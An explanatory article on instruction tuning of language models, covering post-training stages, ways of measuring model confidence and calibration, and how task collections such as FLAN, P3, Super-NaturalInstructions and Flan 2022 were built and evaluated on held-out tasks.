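# Instruction tuning on task collections: generalisation to unseen tasks and loss of calibration

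## Language models, instruction tuning and calibration: the basics

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests. A developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) found in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that a large model trained this way, FLAN, also did better on kinds of task left out of its training. A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match the share of answers that are right. Later work found that models that have gone through instruction tuning, and the further training that usually follows it, tend to be overconfident, meaning that these probabilities are too high. Researchers disagree about which part of the training harms calibration.

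### Next-token prediction and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical parameters, to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a text of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ this is

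$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Suppose a certain context continues with "Paris" 70% of the time. If a model assigns probability $q$ to "Paris" and the rest to the only alternative, its average loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A loss with this property, lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, is called a proper loss.

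A model with only this training is a base model. People use it by writing a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. The wording matters a lot because the model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. The prompt "The capital of France is" would work better.

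Another option is to put solved examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Their zero-shot prompts contained only a plain-language instruction, while their few-shot prompts also included solved examples, typically 10 to 100. For example, one zero-shot prompt opens with "Translate English to French:" and ends with "cheese =>", and the few-shot version inserts lines such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" in between. The model's weights stay the same in both settings. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction alone can leave the expected format unclear even to a person.

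The older alternative was fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A developer continues training the model on labelled examples of one task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This gives strong results on that task, but every new task needs its own dataset, and the model may learn to rely on accidental features of the data.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with the task stated in words each time. Lambert's question about France shows what changes:

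| Situation | Text supplied | Text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sentence to complete | The capital of France is | Paris |
| Base model, question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of Germany? … |
| Training example for instruction tuning | What is the capital of France? | The capital of France is Paris. |

The loss is still cross-entropy, but developers commonly count it only on the answer. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes it, for an instruction $I$ and an answer with tokens $C_1, \dots, C_n$, as

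$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

The model therefore learns to produce answers and is not trained to predict instructions. For assistants, developers also wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

The base model often already contains the relevant fact. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model built by further training that base model, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

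### What happens to a model before release

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model between pretraining and release. The first stage is normally instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. In the strict sense, "instruction tuning" refers only to this stage.

Preference training usually comes next. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model $\pi$ then generates answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and training pushes it towards answers with a high predicted reward $r$. Shi gives the objective as

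$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets by without the separate reward model. It takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt and lowers

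$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both methods work from judgments of which answer is better, and neither formula has a term for how often answers at a given probability turn out to be right.

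Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines the reward, for example by testing whether the final number in the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

The proportions of data used at each stage have changed. By Lambert's figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the early pattern, used about 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek R1 had a first supervised stage, long reinforcement learning, more supervised training on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, and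 Lambert notes that recipes still vary widely.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the cleanest example for study. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the Think and Instruct versions with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Another version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The team also released the training data and the intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Such checkpoints let researchers find the stage at which a behaviour changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for two models asked to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

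Late in the training of the Olmo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed in instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training. A comparison of a model before and after instruction tuning can therefore start from a base model that has already been trained on some instructions.

Many papers on calibration use "instruction-tuned" for any model that has been through all of post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) treats "instruction-tuned" and "post-trained" as equivalent, and the models it tests include Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned its models on instructions and then trained them further with DPO, over several rounds. The "Instruction-Tuning" section of *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes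 both learning from a larger teacher model and a phase of reinforcement learning. Such models are better called released instruct models. Their overconfidence reflects post-training as a whole, so it is not by itself evidence that the supervised stage causes overconfidence.

### Task collections and assistant data

Instruction data come in two broad kinds, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the other.

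The first kind is the task collection, which researchers build by taking existing datasets for language tasks, such as translation or deciding whether a film review is positive, and rewriting the examples as instructions with answers. Wei and colleagues converted 62 public datasets for FLAN, and Lambert counts the T0 and Natural Instructions projects in the same line of work. Many of the tasks have short answers, often one label from a fixed list, and the correct answers come from the original datasets.

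Open-ended assistant data look more like what people type into a chatbot. The usual example is Alpaca, which consists of 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*). Humans wrote other sets of this kind, and sizes differ enormously. Shi contrasts LIMA, which has about a thousand carefully chosen prompts, with Flan V2, a later task collection of more than a million question–answer pairs.

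The difference between labelled task datasets and open-ended requests could plausibly affect calibration in two ways. First, a sentiment dataset with thousands of labelled reviews gives the model many chances to learn how often each label is right, whereas a training example for a birthday poem request shows only one of many acceptable poems. Second, when another model wrote the responses, the new model learns to imitate them, including any tendency to sound certain.

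### Reading a model's confidence

Before anyone can say whether a model is overconfident, they need a number for its confidence. There are four common ways to get one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer letter. The prompt gives a question with options A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Wei and colleagues point out that when answers are in words, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, so that the word "yes" itself looks unlikely. Using letters avoids this problem. Chat models often open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the probability of the first token then has little to do with the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid this by placing "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

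For longer answers, researchers can estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how often they agree. If 14 of 20 answers name the same city, the confidence in that city is 0.70. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but researchers have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

A third approach is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability that the model assigns to the token "true", known as P(True). This probability reflects the model's judgment of the answer, so it can differ from the probability that the model generates that answer.

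Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigned them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. These values are a convention, and a model may not use "somewhat high" for answers that are correct two-thirds of the time.

These four numbers can disagree for one model on one question, so a claim that training harmed calibration always needs the method attached.

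### Measuring calibration

If a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 and is well calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. Meteorologists judged forecasters this way long before language models existed. Zhu and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. Plotting the accuracy in each bin against confidence gives a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and the curve of an overconfident model sags below it. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, and Zhu and colleagues warn that bins with very few answers can mislead.

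The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, and $B_m$ as the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. Zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute values, too little confidence raises the ECE just as too much does, and one has to look at the diagram or the averages to tell which it is.

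The ECE also depends on which confidences go into the bins. If a model gives option A 0.70 and the other three options 0.10 each, a study that scores only the top answer bins one confidence, 0.70. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options, so they also bin the three confidences of 0.10, each counted as right or wrong. The two versions measure somewhat different things, so their values are not comparable.

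A low ECE does not make a model useful, either. If a model gave 0.25 to every option of every four-option question, its ECE over all options would be zero, since exactly a quarter of the options are right. For this reason many studies add the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

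As with cross-entropy, a lower Brier score is better, and the score is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The indifferent model gets 0.1875, and a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 1 would get 0. The score also improves when a model is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it mixes calibration with ability.

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy and calibration can diverge. A model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after tuning, and only its top answer to each counts.

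| | Answers | Confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 400 | 0.50 | 48% | 0.02 |
| | 600 | 0.80 | 81% | 0.01 |
| After tuning | 200 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.20 |
| | 800 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.20 |

Before tuning, the model gets 192 + 486 = 678 answers right, an accuracy of 67.8%, and its ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.014. After tuning, it gets 100 + 600 = 700 right, an accuracy of 70%, but its ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.20. The model is now more accurate but less calibrated. Its average confidence has risen from 68% to 90%, while its accuracy has risen by only 2.2 points, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.192 to 0.240. One in four of the answers given with 0.95 confidence is wrong, although that confidence implies an error rate of one in twenty.

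## How a task collection is built and a model trained on it

Wei and colleagues built FLAN's training data from 62 public datasets because writing dozens of new training tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They sorted the datasets into twelve task clusters, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The clusters matter mainly for testing. For each cluster the team wanted to test, it trained a separate model with that whole cluster left out of the training data.

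### Templates

A sentiment dataset starts as a list of film reviews, each with a label such as 0 or 1, but a language model needs a request and an answer in words. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, 620 in all. To produce a training example, a program picks one of the dataset's templates at random and fills its slots with the data.

Most templates state the dataset's original task in different words, but up to three of the ten turn the task around. Three invented templates, applied to one review, show the difference:

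| Template | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Is this film review positive or negative? "Slow to start, but I loved the ending." Options: positive, negative | positive |
| Same task, reworded | "Slow to start, but I loved the ending." Would this person recommend the film? Options: yes, no | yes |
| Inverted task | Write a positive review of a film. | Slow to start, but I loved the ending. |

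Wei and colleagues added the inverted templates for variety. Inversion also changes the kind of answer the model learns from. The first two rows each have one right answer, while the review in the third row is one of many acceptable ones.

### Why the answer options are listed

In translation the model simply writes its answer, but in classification only a few answers are permitted. Brown and colleagues dealt with this in GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers and taking the highest, a method known as rank classification. This comparison can be distorted when the model spreads probability over synonyms. Suppose the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "correct" 0.15, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.30. Rank classification picks "no", even though the affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.50.

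Wei and colleagues therefore ended each classification prompt with a list of the permitted answers. The correct answer in training is always on the list, so the model learns to concentrate its probability on the listed answers. This also makes its confidence easier to read, because when almost all of the probability is on "yes" and "no", little can have gone to synonyms.

### Mixing datasets of different sizes

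Public datasets range from a few hundred examples to hundreds of thousands. If a program simply pooled them and drew at random, the largest would take up nearly the whole mixture. Wei and colleagues first cut every dataset to at most 30,000 examples. They then sampled in proportion to size, but counted no dataset as larger than 3,000. With $n_i$ as the size of dataset $i$ and $K$ as the cap, its share of the mixture is

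$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

For a mixture of only three datasets, this gives:

| Examples in the dataset | Share without any limit | Examples kept | Size counted | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 46% |
| 400,000 | 97.4% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 46% |

In 65,000 draws, the program would use each example from the smallest dataset about ten times, each from the middle one three times and each of the 30,000 from the largest once. Giving each dataset a third of the draws would balance them more evenly, but the program would then use each of the smallest dataset's 500 examples about 43 times, and the model might memorise them. The cap is a compromise that gives small datasets a larger share of the draws while limiting how often their examples repeat.

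### The training run and the loss

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Instruction tuning took 30,000 steps with a batch of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total, which is about 0.01% of the pretraining total. The learning rate (the factor that scales each change to the weights) was $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The run lasted around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Prompts could have up to 1,024 tokens and answers up to 256. The team packed several short examples into one sequence to save computation.

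The usual loss is the answer-only one introduced earlier. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, average it over all the answer tokens in a dataset of prompts $P_i$ and answers $R_i$, where $r_i^{(j)}$ is token $j$ of answer $i$ and $|R_i|$ is the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |R_i|} \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log P\big(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

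The loss is averaged over all answer tokens, so a 40-token translation counts forty times as much as a one-token label for a film review, however long the review is. A dataset that supplies 46% of the examples may therefore supply far more or far less than 46% of the loss.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so training on many similar reviews favours probabilities that match how often each label is correct. But the target for each example puts all the probability on one answer. To restore calibration, some researchers use label smoothing, which moves a little of that probability to other tokens.

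### What later collections changed

The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, has more varied wording than FLAN. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built a tool for writing templates and invited other researchers to use it. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed, and when the paper came out P3 had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Each template has an input half and an answer half. For natural language inference, one input half reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the answer half turns the dataset's label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Contributors were free to be inventive. For a dataset of Quora question pairs, one wrote as a site administrator deciding whether to merge two posts.

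Webson and colleagues trained T0, an encoder–decoder model with 11 billion parameters, on part of P3. The encoder processes the prompt and the decoder generates the answer, so the training loss covers only the answer. T0's sampling cap was much looser than FLAN's, which let large datasets keep more of their weight. The team treated a dataset of more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so one with ten templates counted as 50,000.

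FLAN's templates average about eight words of instruction, enough to name a task but not to explain it. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) instead uses full definitions, averaging 56.6 words, which were meant to be sufficient for an ordinary reader to do the task. Each task also has examples of right answers, and usually of wrong ones, with short explanations. The 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Many tasks came from existing datasets. Others came from the intermediate steps of building a dataset, such as rating the quality of a question, and some were small puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

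Other contributors reviewed each definition, and paid crowdworkers also commented on those for the English tasks. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 6,500 examples per task. By default, the prompt for their model Tk-Instruct contains the definition, two correct examples and then the new input. Each task has only one definition, so the variety comes almost entirely from the number of tasks rather than from rewording. Wang and colleagues note that the answers are mostly short, as in much of the public data.

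*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes Flan 2022, which merges three earlier collections (FLAN's data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions) and adds dialogue, programming and reasoning data. It has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. FLAN's data and the new dialogue and programming tasks together make up 46% of the mixture, P3 28% and Super-NaturalInstructions 25%. To choose the weights, the researchers left out one source at a time and measured the effect, then used their judgment to set the final values.

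The larger change was in the format. Flan 2022 mixes zero-shot and few-shot prompts and pairs some of them with chain-of-thought answers, which give the reasoning step by step before the result. The templates also vary where they place the instruction and how they separate the examples, and the multiple-choice templates sometimes omit the list of options, so a model cannot rely on one layout.

Longpre and colleagues tested these choices by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each one removed in turn. The model trained on the full recipe scored 50.3% zero-shot on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The score fell to 41.7% without the inverted tasks and to 45.4% without the balanced weights. Removing either the few-shot prompts or the step-by-step answers lowered it by about three points. However, the model trained without few-shot prompts did slightly better zero-shot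 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks (27.6% against 26.2%), so the paper's claim that mixing formats improves performance in every setting is a little too strong.

### Instructions and answers written by models

All of these collections depend on people to find datasets and write instructions. Self-Instruct, from late 2022, uses a language model for most of that work. People write a small set of seed tasks, and a program prompts GPT-3 with a few of them to generate new instructions, then matching inputs and answers. The program discards instructions that are too similar to existing ones, adds the rest to the pool and repeats. Longpre and colleagues list Self-Instruct at 82,000 examples and a similar project, Unnatural Instructions, at 64,000.

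Alpaca applied this approach with a newer OpenAI model. Its answers average about 65 tokens and its prompts about 20 (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024, *Instruction Fine-Tuning*). There is no original dataset to check the answers against. Volunteers who cleaned the data found invented facts, wrong answers, empty outputs and nonsensical instructions. Training raises the probability of the answers in the data, whether they are right or wrong.

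### Task collections in recent mixtures

Developers now rarely train an assistant on a task collection alone. The Tülu 2 mixture of 2023, which has about 326,000 examples, combines Flan 2022 with human-written conversations from Open Assistant and answers by GPT-4. It also includes Open-Orca, which keeps prompts from the Flan collection but replaces their short answers, such as one-word labels, with longer ones from OpenAI models.

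Only about 90,000 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 instruction examples come from the Flan 2022 task collection. Much of the rest consists of real chatbot conversations, multilingual data, and mathematics and programming problems that models wrote. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data late in base training, including Flan examples and the Tülu 3 instruction set. For post-training, they assembled a new suite named Dolci, with long worked reasoning for the Think version and direct answers and tool use for the Instruct version.

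Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, return to templates on a far larger scale. Their process has four steps:

1. They gathered about 21.5 million real queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction data, FLAN included. After filtering, a small language model replaced the specific names and details with slots, which produced about 18 million templates. A query comparing two particular phones, for example, could become a template for comparing any two products.
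2. A search system matched web documents with templates that they could both fill and answer.
3. A second small model filled the slots from the document and took the answer from it as well. At least 80% of each answer had to be text copied from the document.
4. A third model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those with a 4 or 5.

The result is more than a billion instruction-answer pairs. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the pairs the team made from its largest corpus. About half of those pairs trace back to a single set of search questions, GooAQ, and at most 1% trace back to FLAN.

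Patel and colleagues used these pairs to pretrain models from scratch, whereas FLAN's developers tuned a finished base model. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained for 300 billion tokens on FineInstructions scored 33.0% on the standard version of MixEval, which combines questions from several academic tests. A model trained for the same number of tokens on the original documents scored 24.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction format, because the process of creating the pairs also filters for quality and leaves out the less useful parts of each page.

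The FineInstructions models tend to write long answers and give little probability to a bare option letter or a short phrase, so Patel and colleagues advise against scoring them by the probabilities of answer choices. Calibration shouldn't be measured this way either, because the probability of the letter "B" is a poor measure of a model's confidence if the model seldom answers with a letter.

### Weighting the prompt and the answer

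Several researchers have tested losses that count the prompt as well as the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues give a general formula, with a weight $\lambda_p$ for prompt tokens and $\lambda_r$ for answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_i \Big[ \lambda_p \sum_j \log P\big(p_i^{(j)} \mid p_i^{(<j)}\big) + \lambda_r \sum_j \log P\big(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i, r_i^{(<j)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $p_i^{(j)}$ is token $j$ of prompt $i$, $<j$ means all earlier tokens, and $T$ is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$ gives the answer-only loss. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary next-token prediction over the whole example.

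Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tried the second setting, leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat format. They trained Llama 2 7B on seven datasets. The average over 18 conventional language tasks rose on all seven, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. These gains mostly recovered lost performance, since every model trained with the answer-only loss had scored below the base model. The paper also reports a gain of more than 100% on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% after training on a dataset drawn partly from Flan 2022, but training on LIMA brought no improvement. The method helped most with long prompts and short answers, or with few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, since their models had a higher loss on the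 training data but a lower one on new instruction data.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko varied the prompt weight more finely. They trained two Llama models on three versions of Alpaca with ten weights from 0 to 1, for a total of 60 runs, and tested each on 13 benchmarks. For the version with very short answers, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with an estimated peak at 0.24. For the two versions with long answers, they found no significant relationship, but their statistical model did not fit those data properly, so they could have missed a small effect. The benefit was under two points on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks and around twenty on long-answer ones, where a weight near 1 worked best. They had made the short-answer dataset artificially, by reversing long examples so that the model had to predict the original prompt, which is quite different from an ordinary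 short-answer task such as labelling film reviews.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of weights. The best pair beat the answer-only loss by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, and the answer-only loss did not come first in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Both results are less decisive than they seem, because even if the weights made no difference, the highest of 35 scores would usually exceed any one score chosen in advance, and a given pair would have about a 65% chance of not coming first in any of the 15 combinations.

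The paper also reports that a prompt weight above zero was best in 43 of 75 cases, counting each benchmark separately. But 30 of the 35 pairs have a prompt weight above zero, so picking pairs at random would give about 64 cases. If anything, this count favours giving the prompt no weight. Some of the gains are large, up to 20% for Mistral 7B on a cleaned version of Alpaca. A fair test would choose the weights on one set of benchmarks and measure the gain on another.

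The studies also disagree about the effect of answer length. Shi and colleagues and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that training on the prompt helps when answers are short relative to prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues found higher prompt weights preferable when answers are relatively long, with a rank correlation of 0.5. That correlation comes from three datasets, and 0.5 is the smallest positive value that three untied points can produce, so it is weak evidence against the other two studies. For a task collection full of one-word labels, a small prompt weight is worth trying, though there is little evidence for any particular value.

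All three studies used benchmarks that score answers but not confidence. Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how tuning on Tülu 2 changed the probabilities of the training text. After training with the answer-only loss, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B assigned the reference answers about the same average probability per token as before, but the probability of the prompts fell.

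## Tests on held-out tasks

A model that does well on a task from its training mixture may have learned only that task. To check whether it generalises, researchers leave some tasks out of the mixture and test the trained model on those. They compare its score with that of its base model or another model without instruction tuning. The main studies of this kind date from 2021 and 2022. Their models are out of date, but the studies are still good evidence on generalisation because the researchers chose the training tasks themselves and published the lists.

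### What counts as an unseen task

A test can be new to a model to different degrees. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, distinguish three levels, which sentiment analysis can illustrate:

| What is new | Sentiment data in training | Test | Name in *OPT-IML* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples | Film reviews | Other film reviews from the same dataset | Fully supervised |
| The dataset | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Partially supervised |
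| The type of task | None | Film reviews | Fully held-out |

Holding out a whole task rather than only individual examples makes a large difference to the score. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text from four options. T0, which had no sentence-completion data in its training, scored a median of 33.7% across several prompts. A variant trained on additional datasets, including HellaSwag, scored 85.8% on new examples.

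Some earlier researchers had accepted a new dataset as an unseen task. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster. Even that can be too lenient when two clusters are similar. In paraphrase detection, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, while in inference it judges only whether one follows from the other. "An animal is asleep" follows from "A dog is asleep", but the two are not paraphrases, because the animal might be a cat. Still, training on paraphrases gives a model a lot of practice at comparing two sentences and answering yes or no, so Wei and colleagues left the paraphrase cluster out of training when they tested inference, and vice versa.

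Webson and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping paraphrase data in T0's training even though they tested it on inference. First, a member of the team read through two inference datasets, ANLI and RTE, and found almost no sentence pairs that were also paraphrases. A model that only looked for paraphrases would therefore do badly on these tests. This is a good argument against that shortcut, but the two tasks could still share a more general skill. Second, earlier work had found that training on paraphrases before training on RTE gives worse results than training on RTE alone. This is weaker evidence, because both models in that comparison had labelled inference examples to learn from and T0 had none.

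The disagreement affects the comparison between the two models. T0's median score on RTE was 81.2%, higher than FLAN's average of 78.3%, although FLAN has more than ten times as many parameters. But T0 was trained on paraphrase tasks and FLAN was not, so the result doesn't show that T0's recipe generalises better.

A test can also leak into training through shared text. One dataset often yields several tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and writing questions about it. Wang and colleagues removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English part of their study. Iyer and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences shared by training and test examples. They checked by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped, and removed a task wherever the overlap could give an unfair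 advantage.

### FLAN's results

FLAN outscored zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For each dataset, these counts use the FLAN template that scored best on the development set. GPT-3 differs from FLAN in size and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

The comparison with FLAN's own base model, LaMDA-PT, is cleaner. Because LaMDA-PT handles plain instructions poorly, Wei and colleagues gave it the prompts written for GPT-3. FLAN did better on most datasets, but on only three of seven tasks testing commonsense or coreference (working out what a word such as "she" refers to). These seven tasks were already phrased as text to complete, as in pretraining. Where FLAN did worse, the recorded losses were small: 0.6 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on the pronoun test Winogrande and 0.2 on a similar test, WSC273.

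This failure helps to explain the successes. If instruction tuning had mainly given the model more knowledge or better reasoning, its scores on these tasks should have risen too. Wei and colleagues conclude that an instruction is largely redundant when the prompt is already a text to complete. Their results for the base model with solved examples in the prompt support this reading:

| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
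|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |

The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. In translation and on TriviaQA, a few examples in the prompt brought the base model almost to FLAN's level. The base model could already do these tasks once the prompt made clear what to do, and instruction tuning made the examples unnecessary. On Winogrande, where the prompt was already clear, neither examples nor tuning helped.

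The last two rows are harder to explain by the recognition of requests alone. In StoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a short story, which is close to text completion, yet FLAN gained 12.7 points. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, FLAN scored far above the few-shot base model. FLAN's training on lists of answer options may explain part of these results, but it may also have learned more than how to recognise requests.

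### Results from later collections

Webson and colleagues trained a single T0 model and tested it on four types of task absent from its training data: inference, coreference, sentence completion and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They also excluded every dataset used to evaluate GPT-3 from the training data. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, two of the tests on which FLAN had not improved either. At least one of three T0 variants beat all the comparison models on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems. That count is somewhat generous because it takes the best of three variants on each task.

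Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. Their model wrote its answers freely even in classification tasks, where the FLAN and T0 studies ranked the permitted options. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Each prompt included two solved examples, so this was a few-shot test. On the English tasks, their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, compared with 45.0 for GPT-3 and 52.1 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human preferences. A model trained directly on the test tasks reached 74.3, so instructions and examples did not fully replace training on the task. Crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases.

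On the 35 tasks in other languages, the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and GPT-3 scored 51.3. But a program that just copied the answer from one of the examples in the prompt scored 50.3, so GPT-3's score is almost no evidence of ability.

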